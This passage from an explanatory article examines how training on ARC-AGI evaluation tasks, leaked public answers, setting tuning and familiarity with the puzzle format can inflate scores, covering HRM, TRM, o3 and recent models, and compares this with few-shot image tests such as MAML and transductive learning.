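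A cleaner experiment would keep the training set in every run and vary only the number of evaluation puzzles. One model would learn from the training set and all 400 evaluation puzzles, and 400 other models would each learn from the training set and a single evaluation puzzle. The difference in score would measure the benefit of the other evaluation puzzles alone. Vakde's full run costs 67 cents, so 400 slightly shorter ones would cost less than

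400 × $0.67 = $268.

Comparing HRM's 41% with CompressARC's 20% is much less informative, because the two solvers have little in common. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer of HRM's size on all of HRM's data, and it only matched CompressARC's score. Joint training on 960 tasks is therefore not enough by itself to beat a good method that uses only one task.

### Learning from other puzzles in advance

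A solver can also learn from public puzzles before the test and then adapt to the evaluation tasks. *How to Train Your HRM* examines how to divide limited computing time between these stages. It finds that pretraining gives early gains that may not last, and that training on all tasks from the training and evaluation sets together works best. Specialising a copy of the model for each puzzle should typically take no more than a third of the computing time available at the test. These results suggest that joint training uses limited computing time well, but they don't show how well separate training would do with more time.

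McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, faced the same problem when entering TRM in the 2025 competition. Training TRM from scratch took about 48 hours on four H100 processors, while the competition allowed 12 hours on four processors that were about an eighth as fast. This gave McGovern

1/4 of the time × 1/8 of the speed = 1/32 of the computing needed.

McGovern therefore trained TRM beforehand on 1,280 public tasks and used the competition run only to adapt it to the hidden ones. The original training took more than 700,000 updates, and the adaptation took 12,500.

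The adaptation worked only if it changed the whole network. TRM needs new embeddings for every new task, and when McGovern trained only those and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score was close to zero. This result counts against a simple version of the lookup-table idea, in which the embedding holds a program and a general-purpose network runs it. If the network could already run any program, a new embedding should have been enough. However, the network had been trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks and was being adapted to ARC-AGI-2 ones, so it may have lacked some operations that the harder puzzles require.

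McGovern also compared training a network of the same size on one task, on 8 tasks and on 120 tasks. Separate training seemed able to reach a similar score but needed more computing time in total. This appears to conflict with Vakde's drop from 44% to 20%, but McGovern describes the comparison informally and gives no scores for it, so it is weak evidence.

Pretraining may explain the conflict. Part of McGovern's evidence comes from adapting a model already trained on many public puzzles, whereas each of Vakde's separate copies had to learn from scratch from about three examples. Akyürek and colleagues' earlier results fit this explanation, since their language model was first trained on ARC-like puzzles and then improved greatly when trained on one task at a time. If the explanation is right, much of what a model gains from other evaluation puzzles is general knowledge about ARC that it could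 also get from the training set.

N8python's small transformer improved even more. With 50 million parameters, it solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks before test-time training. More pretraining did not help, and a network nearly nine times as large, trained on fewer tokens, reached only 9.25%. After test-time training, the smaller model scored 47.75%, and combining the predictions of three separately adapted copies gave 51.5%. It is unclear from N8python's summary whether each copy trained on all the puzzles together or on one at a time.

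Part of that rise comes from voting and a second answer rather than from training. The 9% comes from a single prediction on the original grid, while the 47.75% comes from two answers chosen from 128 augmented predictions. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM solved 29.25% of the tasks with a single prediction and 40% with a vote over 1,000 versions. If voting and the second answer added about the same 11 points to the score of N8python's model, the weight updates would still account for about 28 points of the 39-point rise.

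Augmentation complicates these comparisons further, because a solver can use the extra versions of a puzzle for both training and voting. In ARC Prize's tests of HRM, reducing the number of versions used in training made more difference than reducing the number of votes, though HRM did almost as well with 300 versions of each task as with the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

### Why McGovern could not rehearse

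McGovern's work also shows a problem with training on evaluation tasks that is unrelated to cheating. Before entering the competition, McGovern wanted to estimate how well TRM would adapt to new puzzles. The obvious test was to adapt it to the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and check its answers, but a model trained with the original TRM recipe had already trained on those tasks' demonstration pairs, so the tasks were not new to it.

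Suppose TRM's pretraining included the mirror-image toy task's three demonstration pairs, in up to 1,000 versions. Its weights would then already encode something like "reverse each row". Another 12,500 updates on the same pairs would test how well TRM keeps learning a familiar task, whereas in the competition it would have to learn an unfamiliar one within 12,500 updates. The rehearsal score would probably be too high, even though TRM had never seen the toy task's answer.

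McGovern could have left all 120 tasks out of pretraining, but hardly any other public tasks matched the hidden ones in difficulty. For two later models, McGovern held back only 10. The adapted models solved none of these, which revealed very little. A model that solves 7% of such tasks has a

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%

chance of failing all ten.

Another workaround was to adapt a model trained on ARC-AGI-1 to the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This was good enough to compare methods of adaptation, although six tasks appeared in both collections. To find out how well the ARC-AGI-2 models adapted, McGovern had to enter them in the competition, which accepted one submission a day.

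Once TRM has trained on a task's demonstration pairs, we therefore can't use that task to measure how quickly or how well it learns something new. TRM's public score is still a valid count of the withheld answers it got right.

### Public and hidden scores

Hidden puzzles avoid this problem because the developer can't include them in pretraining, and they provide a check on public scores. The table compares public and hidden scores and gives each gap in standard errors, which measure how much a result typically varies by chance.

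| Solver | Version | Public score | Hidden score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 32% | 1.7 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 2024 ensemble | ARC-AGI-1 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 2.8 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 2% | 1.3 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 6.2% | 0.5 |
| TRM as adapted by McGovern | ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 6.67% | 0.9 |

HRM's result on ARC-AGI-1 has attracted the most attention. Its public score comes from 400 tasks and its hidden score from 100 semi-private ones. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives

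public: √(0.41 × 0.59 / 400) ≈ 0.025

hidden: √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.047

gap: √(0.025² + 0.047²) ≈ 0.053.

The gap of 0.09 is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard and HRM had no special advantage on either, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9 times in 100.

The sets also differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize considers the nine-point gap "on the high side of normal variation". It says overfitting to the public set could have reduced HRM's hidden score to about 10% or less, far below the actual 32%.

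This is good evidence against large-scale leakage, but a sample of 100 tasks can't rule out a smaller amount. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the public and hidden scores runs from about −1 to 19 points, so tuning could have added several points to HRM's public score without the hidden run revealing it.

The calculation also leaves out random variation in training. Vakde's model solves 44% of the public tasks in one run, but 55% of them in at least one of several runs, so which puzzles it solves varies between runs. alphaXiv's *TRM Model for ARC-AGI-1* reports reproducing TRM's public score at 43.00% ± 0.16%, compared with the claimed 44.6%. The ±0.16% margin is too small to include the uncertainty from testing on only 400 puzzles, which is about 2.5 points.

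In the notes to its verification of TRM, ARC Prize lists scores of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.76 and $2.10 per task. These are probably hidden scores, because the notes link to the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private sets, though they don't name the set of tasks. The 40% that Roye-Azar and colleagues measured is a separate result, from a copy of TRM that was trained for the public tasks and could not have answered the semi-private ones. That copy performed four inner updates per cycle, while the strongest model in the original paper performed six. If ARC Prize also used four for the hidden run, this could account for part of TRM's small drop.

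The 2024 ensemble of models by Akyürek and colleagues and Li and colleagues had the largest drop. ARC Prize reports 47.5% for the teams' semi-private submission, about 15 points below the public score on its leaderboard. This is the only gap in the table that is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it would exceed ARC Prize's current limit for ARC-AGI-1. Joint training probably did not cause it, because the part of the ensemble that updated its weights did so on one task at a time. The semi-private tasks may have been harder, and Akyürek and colleagues had tuned their settings on some of the public tasks.

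On ARC-AGI-2, the organisers matched the sets for difficulty, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the lower hidden scores in all three cases. But the gaps amount to very few puzzles. HRM's fall from 5% to 2% is a difference of three or four tasks out of 120. McGovern's 10% also followed the full 48 hours of training, while the 6.67% followed a short adaptation. Entering the same pretrained model again with minor changes gave hidden scores from 3.33% to 6.67%, or four to eight tasks. With this much variation, the table can't show whether tuning to the public tasks gave HRM or TRM a small advantage.

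The only evidence of how Vakde's model performs on hidden puzzles is a comment Vakde posted as evilmathkid, which says it is "on par with TRM" on the private set. Vakde gave no score and didn't specify which version of ARC-AGI the comment referred to. The 2026 competition used ARC-AGI-2, on which TRM has a verified score of 6.2% and Vakde's model scores 7% on the public tasks. Vakde may therefore have been comparing two low scores, which would reveal little about whether the model's 44% on ARC-AGI-1 would hold on hidden puzzles.

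Other solvers have no hidden score. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists ARM, a June 2026 variant of TRM, with a self-reported 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The leaderboard labels that score "Public Train", but it gives the same label to TRM's 7.8%, which comes from the public evaluation set, so readers can't tell from the label which tasks ARM attempted.

### What a hidden run can detect

Because HRM also trained on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs, its hidden score includes the same kind of help as its public score. Roughly,

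public score − hidden score = effect of leaked answers + effect of tuning to the public set + difference in difficulty + chance.

Training on demonstration pairs raises both scores, so its effect cancels and does not appear on the right-hand side, though the cancellation may not be exact. HRM could learn from 400 evaluation puzzles in the public run but only 100 in the hidden one, so it may have gained less from joint training there, which could explain a little of the nine-point drop.

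McGovern included the answers to 100 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks in one model's pretraining, which would have made its score on those tasks worthless. Its score on the hidden, semi-private tasks was still valid. It scored 4.25% on them, compared with 6.67% for the model that had not seen the answers, a difference McGovern considers to be within the noise. Seeing the public answers gave the model no visible advantage on the hidden tasks.

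HRM's 32% is therefore strong evidence that it did not need the public answers. It does not address the objection that a solver should attempt each puzzle with fixed weights, because HRM trained on the hidden tasks just as it had on the public ones.

Researchers can measure how much of a score depends on this training only by testing the same model on the same puzzles with and without it. Akyürek and colleagues did this with their language models. N8python's results come close to such a comparison, except that the voting also differed. Researchers can't test HRM and TRM this way in their present form, because these models can't produce answers without the training.

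## Which other kinds of exposure can make an ARC score misleading?

A language model's score can be less trustworthy than HRM's or TRM's, even if its weights stay fixed during the test, because the model may have learned the answers months earlier. The answers to the public evaluation tasks are online, and a developer who collects training text from the web can include them by accident. A model that has memorized the toy task's test output can write 0 0 4, 0 6 4, 6 0 4 without using the demonstration pairs.

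### Public answers in the training data

Anthropic has acknowledged training Claude Opus 4.5 on these answers. The model's *System Card* (2025) originally reported that Anthropic had trained it only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, and gave its scores on the public test tasks. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It replaced the public scores with results from the semi-private set, on which it had not trained.

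The replacement was the right remedy, since the semi-private tasks were not in the training mixture. But the episode shows how little readers can learn from a developer's description of its training data, since this developer got its own description wrong at first. Other companies have published less about their training data. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, cite reports that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data, and they think other leading models have probably had similar exposure.

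Training on public answers doesn't make a score misleading if the score comes from different tasks, as MindsAI's 55.5% did in the 2024 competition. But Chollet and colleagues published the evaluation tasks so that researchers could measure their own solvers, and a team that trains on the answers can no longer use those tasks to check its progress. To judge whether a score is contaminated, a reader therefore needs to know both what the solver trained on and which tasks produced the score.

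### When one version contains another's answers

A developer who uses only the ARC-AGI-2 training set can also end up training on ARC-AGI-1 evaluation answers. *Data Understanding*, a page of notes by the competitor Guillermo Barbadillo, reports that the ARC-AGI-2 training set contains almost all the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Half of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks were evaluation tasks, so the ARC-AGI-2 training set must contain most of those evaluation tasks and their answers.

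A solver trained on the ARC-AGI-2 training set, as the organisers allow, has already seen the answers to most of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, so its score on that set is misleading. Vakde used no ARC-AGI-2 tasks for the small transformer, and in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* warned others not to mix the two versions when using public evaluation tasks. Vakde added that mixing should not matter for the private tasks, which is correct as long as those tasks have stayed private.

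There is a much smaller overlap in the other direction. McGovern found that six of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 also appear in ARC-AGI-1, and published a cleaned set of the other 114. Six tasks are worth

6 / 120 = 5 percentage points.

Six tasks are a small part of a 95% score, but TRM's 7.8% on this set is only about nine tasks. If a solver at that level had learned all six answers from ARC-AGI-1, they could account for most of its score.

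The simplest way to filter out duplicates is to compare the task files of the two versions and remove any task that appears in both. This misses copies that someone has rotated or recoloured. To catch those, a developer can convert every pair to a standard form. One method is to turn the pair into each of its eight orientations, replace the colours with letters in order of first appearance, and keep the version that comes first alphabetically. Here are the toy task's first demonstration pair and a disguised copy, which someone has turned by 90 degrees and recoloured from 3 to 7:

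```
                  input                    output

original          3 0 0 / 3 3 0 / 0 0 0    0 0 3 / 0 3 3 / 0 0 0
disguised copy    0 7 7 / 0 7 0 / 0 0 0    0 0 0 / 0 7 0 / 0 7 7

standard form     A A A / A B A / A B B    A B B / A B A / A A A
(of both)
```

A file comparison would not match the two pairs, but they have the same standard form. Nguyen and Trinh used a check based on standard forms to compare 12,000 puzzles they had generated with 19,721 existing tasks, including the published ARC-AGI files, and found no matching task, pair or input.

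Such a check finds copied grids but not copied rules. RE-ARC, the program that makes new grids for known ARC-AGI-1 tasks, could produce a mirror-image puzzle that shares no grid with the toy task. The check would not flag this puzzle, even though a solver trained on it would have practised the toy task's rule.

### Tuning a solver to the test

Answers can also influence a solver when its developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the best public score. The README's warning covers this, but it is hard for outsiders to detect because papers usually report the chosen settings and leave out how many others the developer tried.

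A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all equally good, with a true score of 44%. On 400 tasks, chance gives each measured score a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the developer would report a score that is too high by about

1.87 × 2.5 ≈ 4.7 points.

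Real settings are not independent, because similar solvers tend to solve the same tasks. If all 20 settings shared half of the variance, the excess would fall to about 3.3 points. The standard error is also about 2.5 points for a solver that scores 8% on the 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. For that solver, an excess of four or five points would be at least half of its true score.

The same thing can happen across a whole community. When announcing the first version of the small transformer, which scored 27.5%, Vakde predicted that a search over settings would raise the score to about 35% and invited readers to run such searches themselves. If a hundred people do this on the same public tasks and only the most successful one posts a result, that result will tend to be too high even if everyone is honest.

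A team can tune its solver to any score it sees repeatedly, even if the tasks are hidden. Nguyen and Trinh used the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 to compare training data and settings for three models. When they reran identical configurations of one model, its score varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Five runs of their best configuration of that model had a mean score of 33.06 and a highest score of 34.86. Chance alone would put the best of five runs about 2.3 points above the mean, so the higher score is not evidence of a better solver.

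They report both numbers, so a reader can use the mean. Their top result, 56.67 with a much larger model, is harder to interpret because they had too few repeated runs to estimate that model's variation and had rejected 16 other versions of it. The score is therefore probably a little high, though nothing suggests that tuning explains most of it. A single run on the private tasks would be a better test, but they did not yet have private scores when they wrote.

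### The dispute over o3

The best-known accusation of training on the test concerned OpenAI's use of public training tasks, not evaluation tasks or their answers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize disclosed in a short note in the same post that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and did not know how much of the score came from it.

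A forum post soon accused OpenAI of cheating, but within hours its author withdrew the charge, kept the word only in quotation marks, and added that OpenAI had used the training set as the rules allow. The organisers publish that set to demonstrate the format and let solvers learn Core Knowledge. ARC Prize states in its ARC-AGI-2 repository that developers may train AI models on the training tasks. By the benchmark's own standard, o3's training was ordinary preparation, and none of the 300 tasks it used was on the test.

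The author stood by a different complaint about how scores were compared, arguing in the forum post that people use ARC in two ways. Some test a system built and trained for ARC, while others test whether a general-purpose model can solve unfamiliar puzzles without that preparation. Competition entries belong to the first group, and nobody concludes from their scores that the systems are generally intelligent. Readers put o3 in the second group and compared it with models that, as far as they knew, had not been trained on ARC.

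Other forum users replied that earlier ARC champions had trained on little else without attracting complaints, and that people also need practice before they can do most jobs. One added that almost every advance in machine learning involves some change in data or method, so a warning label on o3 would lead to labels everywhere. These replies are a good defence of OpenAI's conduct, but the comparison between o3 and GPT-4o remains flawed because a reader still can't tell how much of the 70-point difference came from better reasoning and how much from practice.

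Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, found o3's results amazing but also asked whether it would do as well without its training on ARC tasks. As Mitchell reads Chollet's 2019 paper, the benchmark was meant for solvers that need little or no training on ARC itself and only a few demonstrations for each task. The winning entries of 2024 had already disappointed Mitchell on both counts.

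How OpenAI used the 300 tasks also matters. An OpenAI employee said they were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further ARC-specific fine-tuning on the final model. This doesn't settle whether o3 practised them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Three hundred puzzles can provide a lot of practice this way, even if they make up little of the training data.

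In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3 that was different from the earlier model of that name. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC-AGI, but ARC Prize thought the model had probably been indirectly exposed to the tasks because they are public.

| | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
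|---|---|---|
| Direct training on ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | No, according to OpenAI |
| Semi-private score, ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (lower compute), 87.5% (higher compute) | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium effort) |
| Inputs | Text | Text and images |
| Other differences | Much more computation available | Adapted for chat and products |

The 53% score is slightly harsh, because the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. The model solved 57% of the tasks it answered.

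The two models differ in several ways, any of which could explain a gap of 20 or 30 points, so comparing them is not the experiment critics wanted. But the released o3 solved about half of the hidden tasks with no direct ARC training. That makes it less plausible that most of the preview's performance came from ARC data, as the forum author guessed.

The April post also describes the preview's training data more loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant 75% of the 800 public tasks, the preview would have trained on 600 tasks, including at least 200 evaluation tasks. The December note specifies the training set, so the April wording is probably shorthand. Even if the preview did train on evaluation tasks, that would affect only o3's public scores, not the 75.7%.

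### Familiarity with the kind of puzzle

By the end of 2025, the organisers were concerned about a broader kind of overfitting, which a list of training tasks could not rule out. ARC Prize (2025) argued that a model can overfit to ARC without seeing any hidden task if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones and the model has trained on a lot of public material. Chollet and colleagues repeated the argument in their report on the 2025 competition and called the effect "knowledge overfitting". They believe it is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but cannot tell whether developers intend it.

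Their main evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files contain digits, which viewing programs display as colours, and ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think on one task included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's viewers use those colours for 3 and 6, so the model must have learned the convention during training and connected it with grids of digits in this format.

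This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had learned about ARC, but we can infer little from it about what else the model had learned. A model could pick up the colour code from a web page that displayed the evaluation files' answers in colour, but also from a research paper, a viewer's source code, or a discussion of a single training task. The code also doesn't help much with solving puzzles. For example, knowing that 4 is yellow doesn't help a model reflect the toy task's test input. Knowing what kinds of rules ARC's makers like would help, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model knew that. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity improves scores but acknowledge that they can't measure by how much.

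Giving a model the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar notation could help show whether it relies on recognising the format. Arbitrary symbols would replace the digits, and a different layout would replace the usual nested lists. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model does rely on the format, although some of the fall could come from the new notation being harder to read. A steady score would not rule out familiarity with typical ARC rules, because the rules would be unchanged.

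Comparing public and hidden scores cannot detect familiarity with ARC, because it helps a model on both sets. The close match between the ARC-AGI-2 sets makes stolen answers easier to detect, but it also makes practice on public tasks good preparation for the hidden ones.

Exposure to ARC material also distorts comparisons with people. The volunteers who tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks had no special training, and the organisers cite their results to show that people can solve the tasks without any. If a model trained on years of ARC puzzles and discussions matches the average volunteer, it does so after much more practice, so the equal scores don't show that it could solve the tasks without that training.

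New puzzles by other people offer a partial check. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 ARC-style tasks and compared five models on them and on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides producing the usual answer grid, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other input-output pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the public tasks but on only 1% to 8% of the new ones. Their accuracy on ordinary answer grids was also lower on the new tasks.

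Familiarity could explain part of that drop, but so could difficulty. Beger et al. estimate that their tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. They kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it, which doesn't show how hard it is for an ordinary person. Without human scores on both sets, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In the same paper, when the models had to invent a new pair for a public task, some of their pairs exactly matched examples in a published collection. Excluding these matches lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.6 points. The models may have remembered the published pairs, but they also tended to invent the simplest pair that would pass, and simple pairs can easily match by chance.

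### Practice on synthetic puzzles

Developers can deliberately make a model familiar with ARC by training it on generated puzzles in the same style. The best competition entries of 2024 and 2025 did so on a large scale. Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples. This leaks no answers, since nobody outside the foundation knows the private tasks. But it raises the chance that a generated puzzle will share a rule with a hidden one. The model would then only need to recognise a rule it had practised, whereas ARC is meant to test whether it can work out a new one.

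Training on more puzzles does not always raise a model's score. Nguyen and Trinh continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 real ARC tasks, and its mean score on the semi-private tasks rose from 28.96 to 31.72. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules, taking care that each rule behaved differently from the others. No version trained on synthetic tasks did better than the one trained only on real tasks.

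There are two likely reasons, and neither shows that synthetic data is useless. NVARC's model had already learned from millions of synthetic samples, so another hundred thousand may have added little. The new puzzles also did not look much like ARC. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 10.2% in the new puzzles.

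The figure of 1,920 equals the combined size of the public sets of both versions:

400 + 400 + 1,000 + 120 = 1,920.

The real tasks therefore probably included ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. If their answers were included too, only the trained model's semi-private score is meaningful.

McGovern's results also suggest that the breadth of the training tasks matters more than how closely they resemble the test. One model trained for much longer on a narrow selection of 230 hard tasks, including 100 public evaluation tasks with their answers. It scored 1.27% on the semi-private set, while a model trained on the usual wider mixture scored 6.67%. McGovern cannot rule out that the difference was due to chance, but there is no sign that training on the harder tasks helped.

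### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt study this kind of practice on other benchmarks. They call it "training on the test task", meaning training that draws on knowledge of a benchmark's tasks without using its test questions. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to a model's training data because a popular benchmark uses that format. The researchers object that models receive different amounts of such practice, so a difference in scores may reflect preparation more than ability, but they do not regard the practice as misconduct.

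Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on language models of different ages, using a broad multiple-choice exam and a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. As a general remedy, they recommend giving every model plenty of practice before the test, because nobody can remove the practice a model has already had.

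For ARC, this would mean training every language model on the same public training tasks before comparing them on hidden ones. That would have been a fair way to compare o3 with GPT-4o, but only the developer can freely retrain a closed commercial model. The method is also narrower than what ARC's makers had in mind, because it shows which model does best after equal extra practice but not how well any of them would do without it.

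### New versions as a defence

The organisers have responded to all these problems mainly by making new tests. New tasks make stored answers useless and undo most of the benefit of tuning to the old ones. A new version can also leave out weak tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize dropped every evaluation task that any entry had solved in the 2020 competition, because brute-force search had been enough to solve them. According to Barbadillo's notes, these were about half of the old test tasks.

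Scores fell sharply at first. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Most of that fall must be due to difficulty, since the two versions have the same format and whatever o3 knew about ARC grids applied to both. By November 2026, the best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 as well. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
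|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the test setup. In tests by ARC Prize, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

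The lower half of the table is what one would expect if some models had become good at ARC's grid puzzles without becoming equally good at learning in general. Inkling 2 Small solves more than four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2 and almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3's interactive games also require exploration, planning and memory over many moves, and a model may lack those abilities however it learned to solve grids. The upper half is evidence against the strongest form of the familiarity argument, because if the leading models' scores came only from practice on static grids, those models should have failed on ARC-AGI-3 too.

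Developers had time to prepare for the new format, however. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, the highest score at the time. Less than four months later, at least four models were above 97%. The Decoder pointed out that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model on similar games, though The Decoder had no evidence that Anthropic had trained it on the actual test.

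A new version of ARC therefore protects best against familiarity in its first months, when the models being tested were finished before the format was public. But in those months a model may fail because it misunderstands how to submit a move, not because it cannot learn. The protection will also weaken for the puzzles by Beger and colleagues, who have released all 50 along with programs that generate more examples. A model trained after September 2026 may already have practised on these puzzles.

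## How do other few-shot learning tests draw the line?

Image recognition researchers were testing few-shot learning, or how well models learn from a few examples, before ARC existed, and they had their own dispute over what a model may use during the test. In these tests, a model gets a few labelled examples of something new and then has to recognise further cases. Each problem therefore includes examples to learn from, as an ARC task does.

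### A five-way, one-shot test

Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard split of 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing.

To make a five-way, one-shot task, the tester picks five of the 20 test classes, say lion, ant, vase, school bus and electric guitar, and gives the model one labelled photograph of each. These are the support set. The model must then sort a query set of unlabelled photographs, often 75, into the same five classes. Guessing would get 20% right. The tester repeats this with thousands of tasks and averages the scores.

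Beforehand, the model practises on similar tasks made from the 64 training classes. Researchers call this stage meta-training and the scored stage meta-testing. The parts correspond closely to ARC's:

| Few-shot image test | ARC |
|---|---|
| Meta-training tasks | Tasks in the training set |
| Meta-test tasks | Tasks in an evaluation set |
| Support set | Demonstration pairs |
| Query images | Test inputs |
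| Labels of the query images | Test outputs |

### Learning from the support set

In this field, updating a model's weights on the support set of a meta-test task is a normal way to take the test. The best-known example is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Let θ be the weights after meta-training. For test task i, MAML measures the model's error L on the support set and changes the weights to reduce it:

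θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set i)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. After one or more steps, the model classifies the query images with θᵢ, then returns to θ for the next task. During meta-training, MAML runs the same procedure on training tasks and adjusts θ so that the updated weights do better on those tasks' query images. It scored 48.70% on five-way, one-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, while an ordinary fine-tuning baseline scored 28.86%.

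MAML therefore trains on labelled data from the tasks that determine its score, which is level 2 in the scheme of access levels. Finn and colleagues define the score as "the model's performance after learning from K samples". They generally keep the meta-test tasks out of meta-training. By this standard, Akyürek and colleagues' per-task training on ARC is ordinary few-shot learning. HRM and TRM depart from this standard by learning from training and evaluation tasks in a single run.

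A simpler experiment shows why a jointly trained model needs to know which task it is working on. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and starting point. The learner sees a few points on the wave and must predict the rest. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, point out that a network trained on all the waves together learns a flat line, because the waves average to zero everywhere. MAML avoids this by making separate weights for each wave, while HRM adds an embedding for each task. Finn and colleagues also tested an "oracle" network that was given each wave's true height and starting point, whereas HRM has to learn its embeddings.

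### Transduction

The dispute in image recognition was about the query images. Could a model look at all 75 before classifying any of them?

Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace transductive learning to Vladimir Vapnik's work in the 1970s. A transductive learner gets the test cases in advance, without their labels, and only has to label those, whereas an inductive learner finds a general rule from labelled examples and applies it to whatever cases arrive. Vapnik argued that nobody should solve a harder problem as a step towards solving an easier one, and a rule for every possible case is harder to find than answers for a known few.

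Thorsten Joachims applied this to sorting documents. Suppose someone marks one search result as relevant and another as irrelevant, and a program must sort the rest of the collection. Here is a simplified version of an example Joachims gives in a chapter of the same book:

```
document    words                label

1           nuclear, physics     science
2           physics, atom        ?
3           atom                 ?
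4           parsley              ?
5           parsley, basil       ?
6           basil, salt          cookery
```

Document 3 has no words in common with either labelled document, so a learner trained only on those two can't classify it. Document 2 links document 3 to document 1, because it shares "atom" with the former and "physics" with the latter. Similarly, document 5 links document 4 to cookery. Joachims's method, the transductive support vector machine, searches for labels for the unlabelled documents that keep the boundary between the classes as far as possible from every document, labelled or not.

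Joachims (1999) tested the method on Reuters news stories in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*. The method's advantage over the ordinary version was largest with 17 labelled stories and shrank as more were labelled. With 17 labelled stories, the advantage grew as test stories were added, up to the full 3,299.

Unlabelled cases help only if the pattern of inputs is related to the labels. For example, documents on the same topic tend to share words, so they form clusters that match the topics. Chapelle and colleagues warn that without such a connection, unlabelled cases add nothing and may mislead the learner. Joachims's chapter cites work on predicting protein function in which the transductive method did significantly worse than the ordinary one.

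Most ARC tasks have only one test input, which can't form a cluster, so a solver can learn little this way. In the toy task, the test input doesn't help a solver choose between reflecting each row and moving blocks of colour across without reversing them, because both rules apply to it equally well. A test input can help when it rules out a rule. If a solver suspects that the rule is "recolour the largest shape" and the test input has two equally large shapes, the solver has a reason to reconsider. It can reconsider without changing its weights, which is consistent with Vakde's small transformer gaining nothing from training on inputs.

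### When the other query images help

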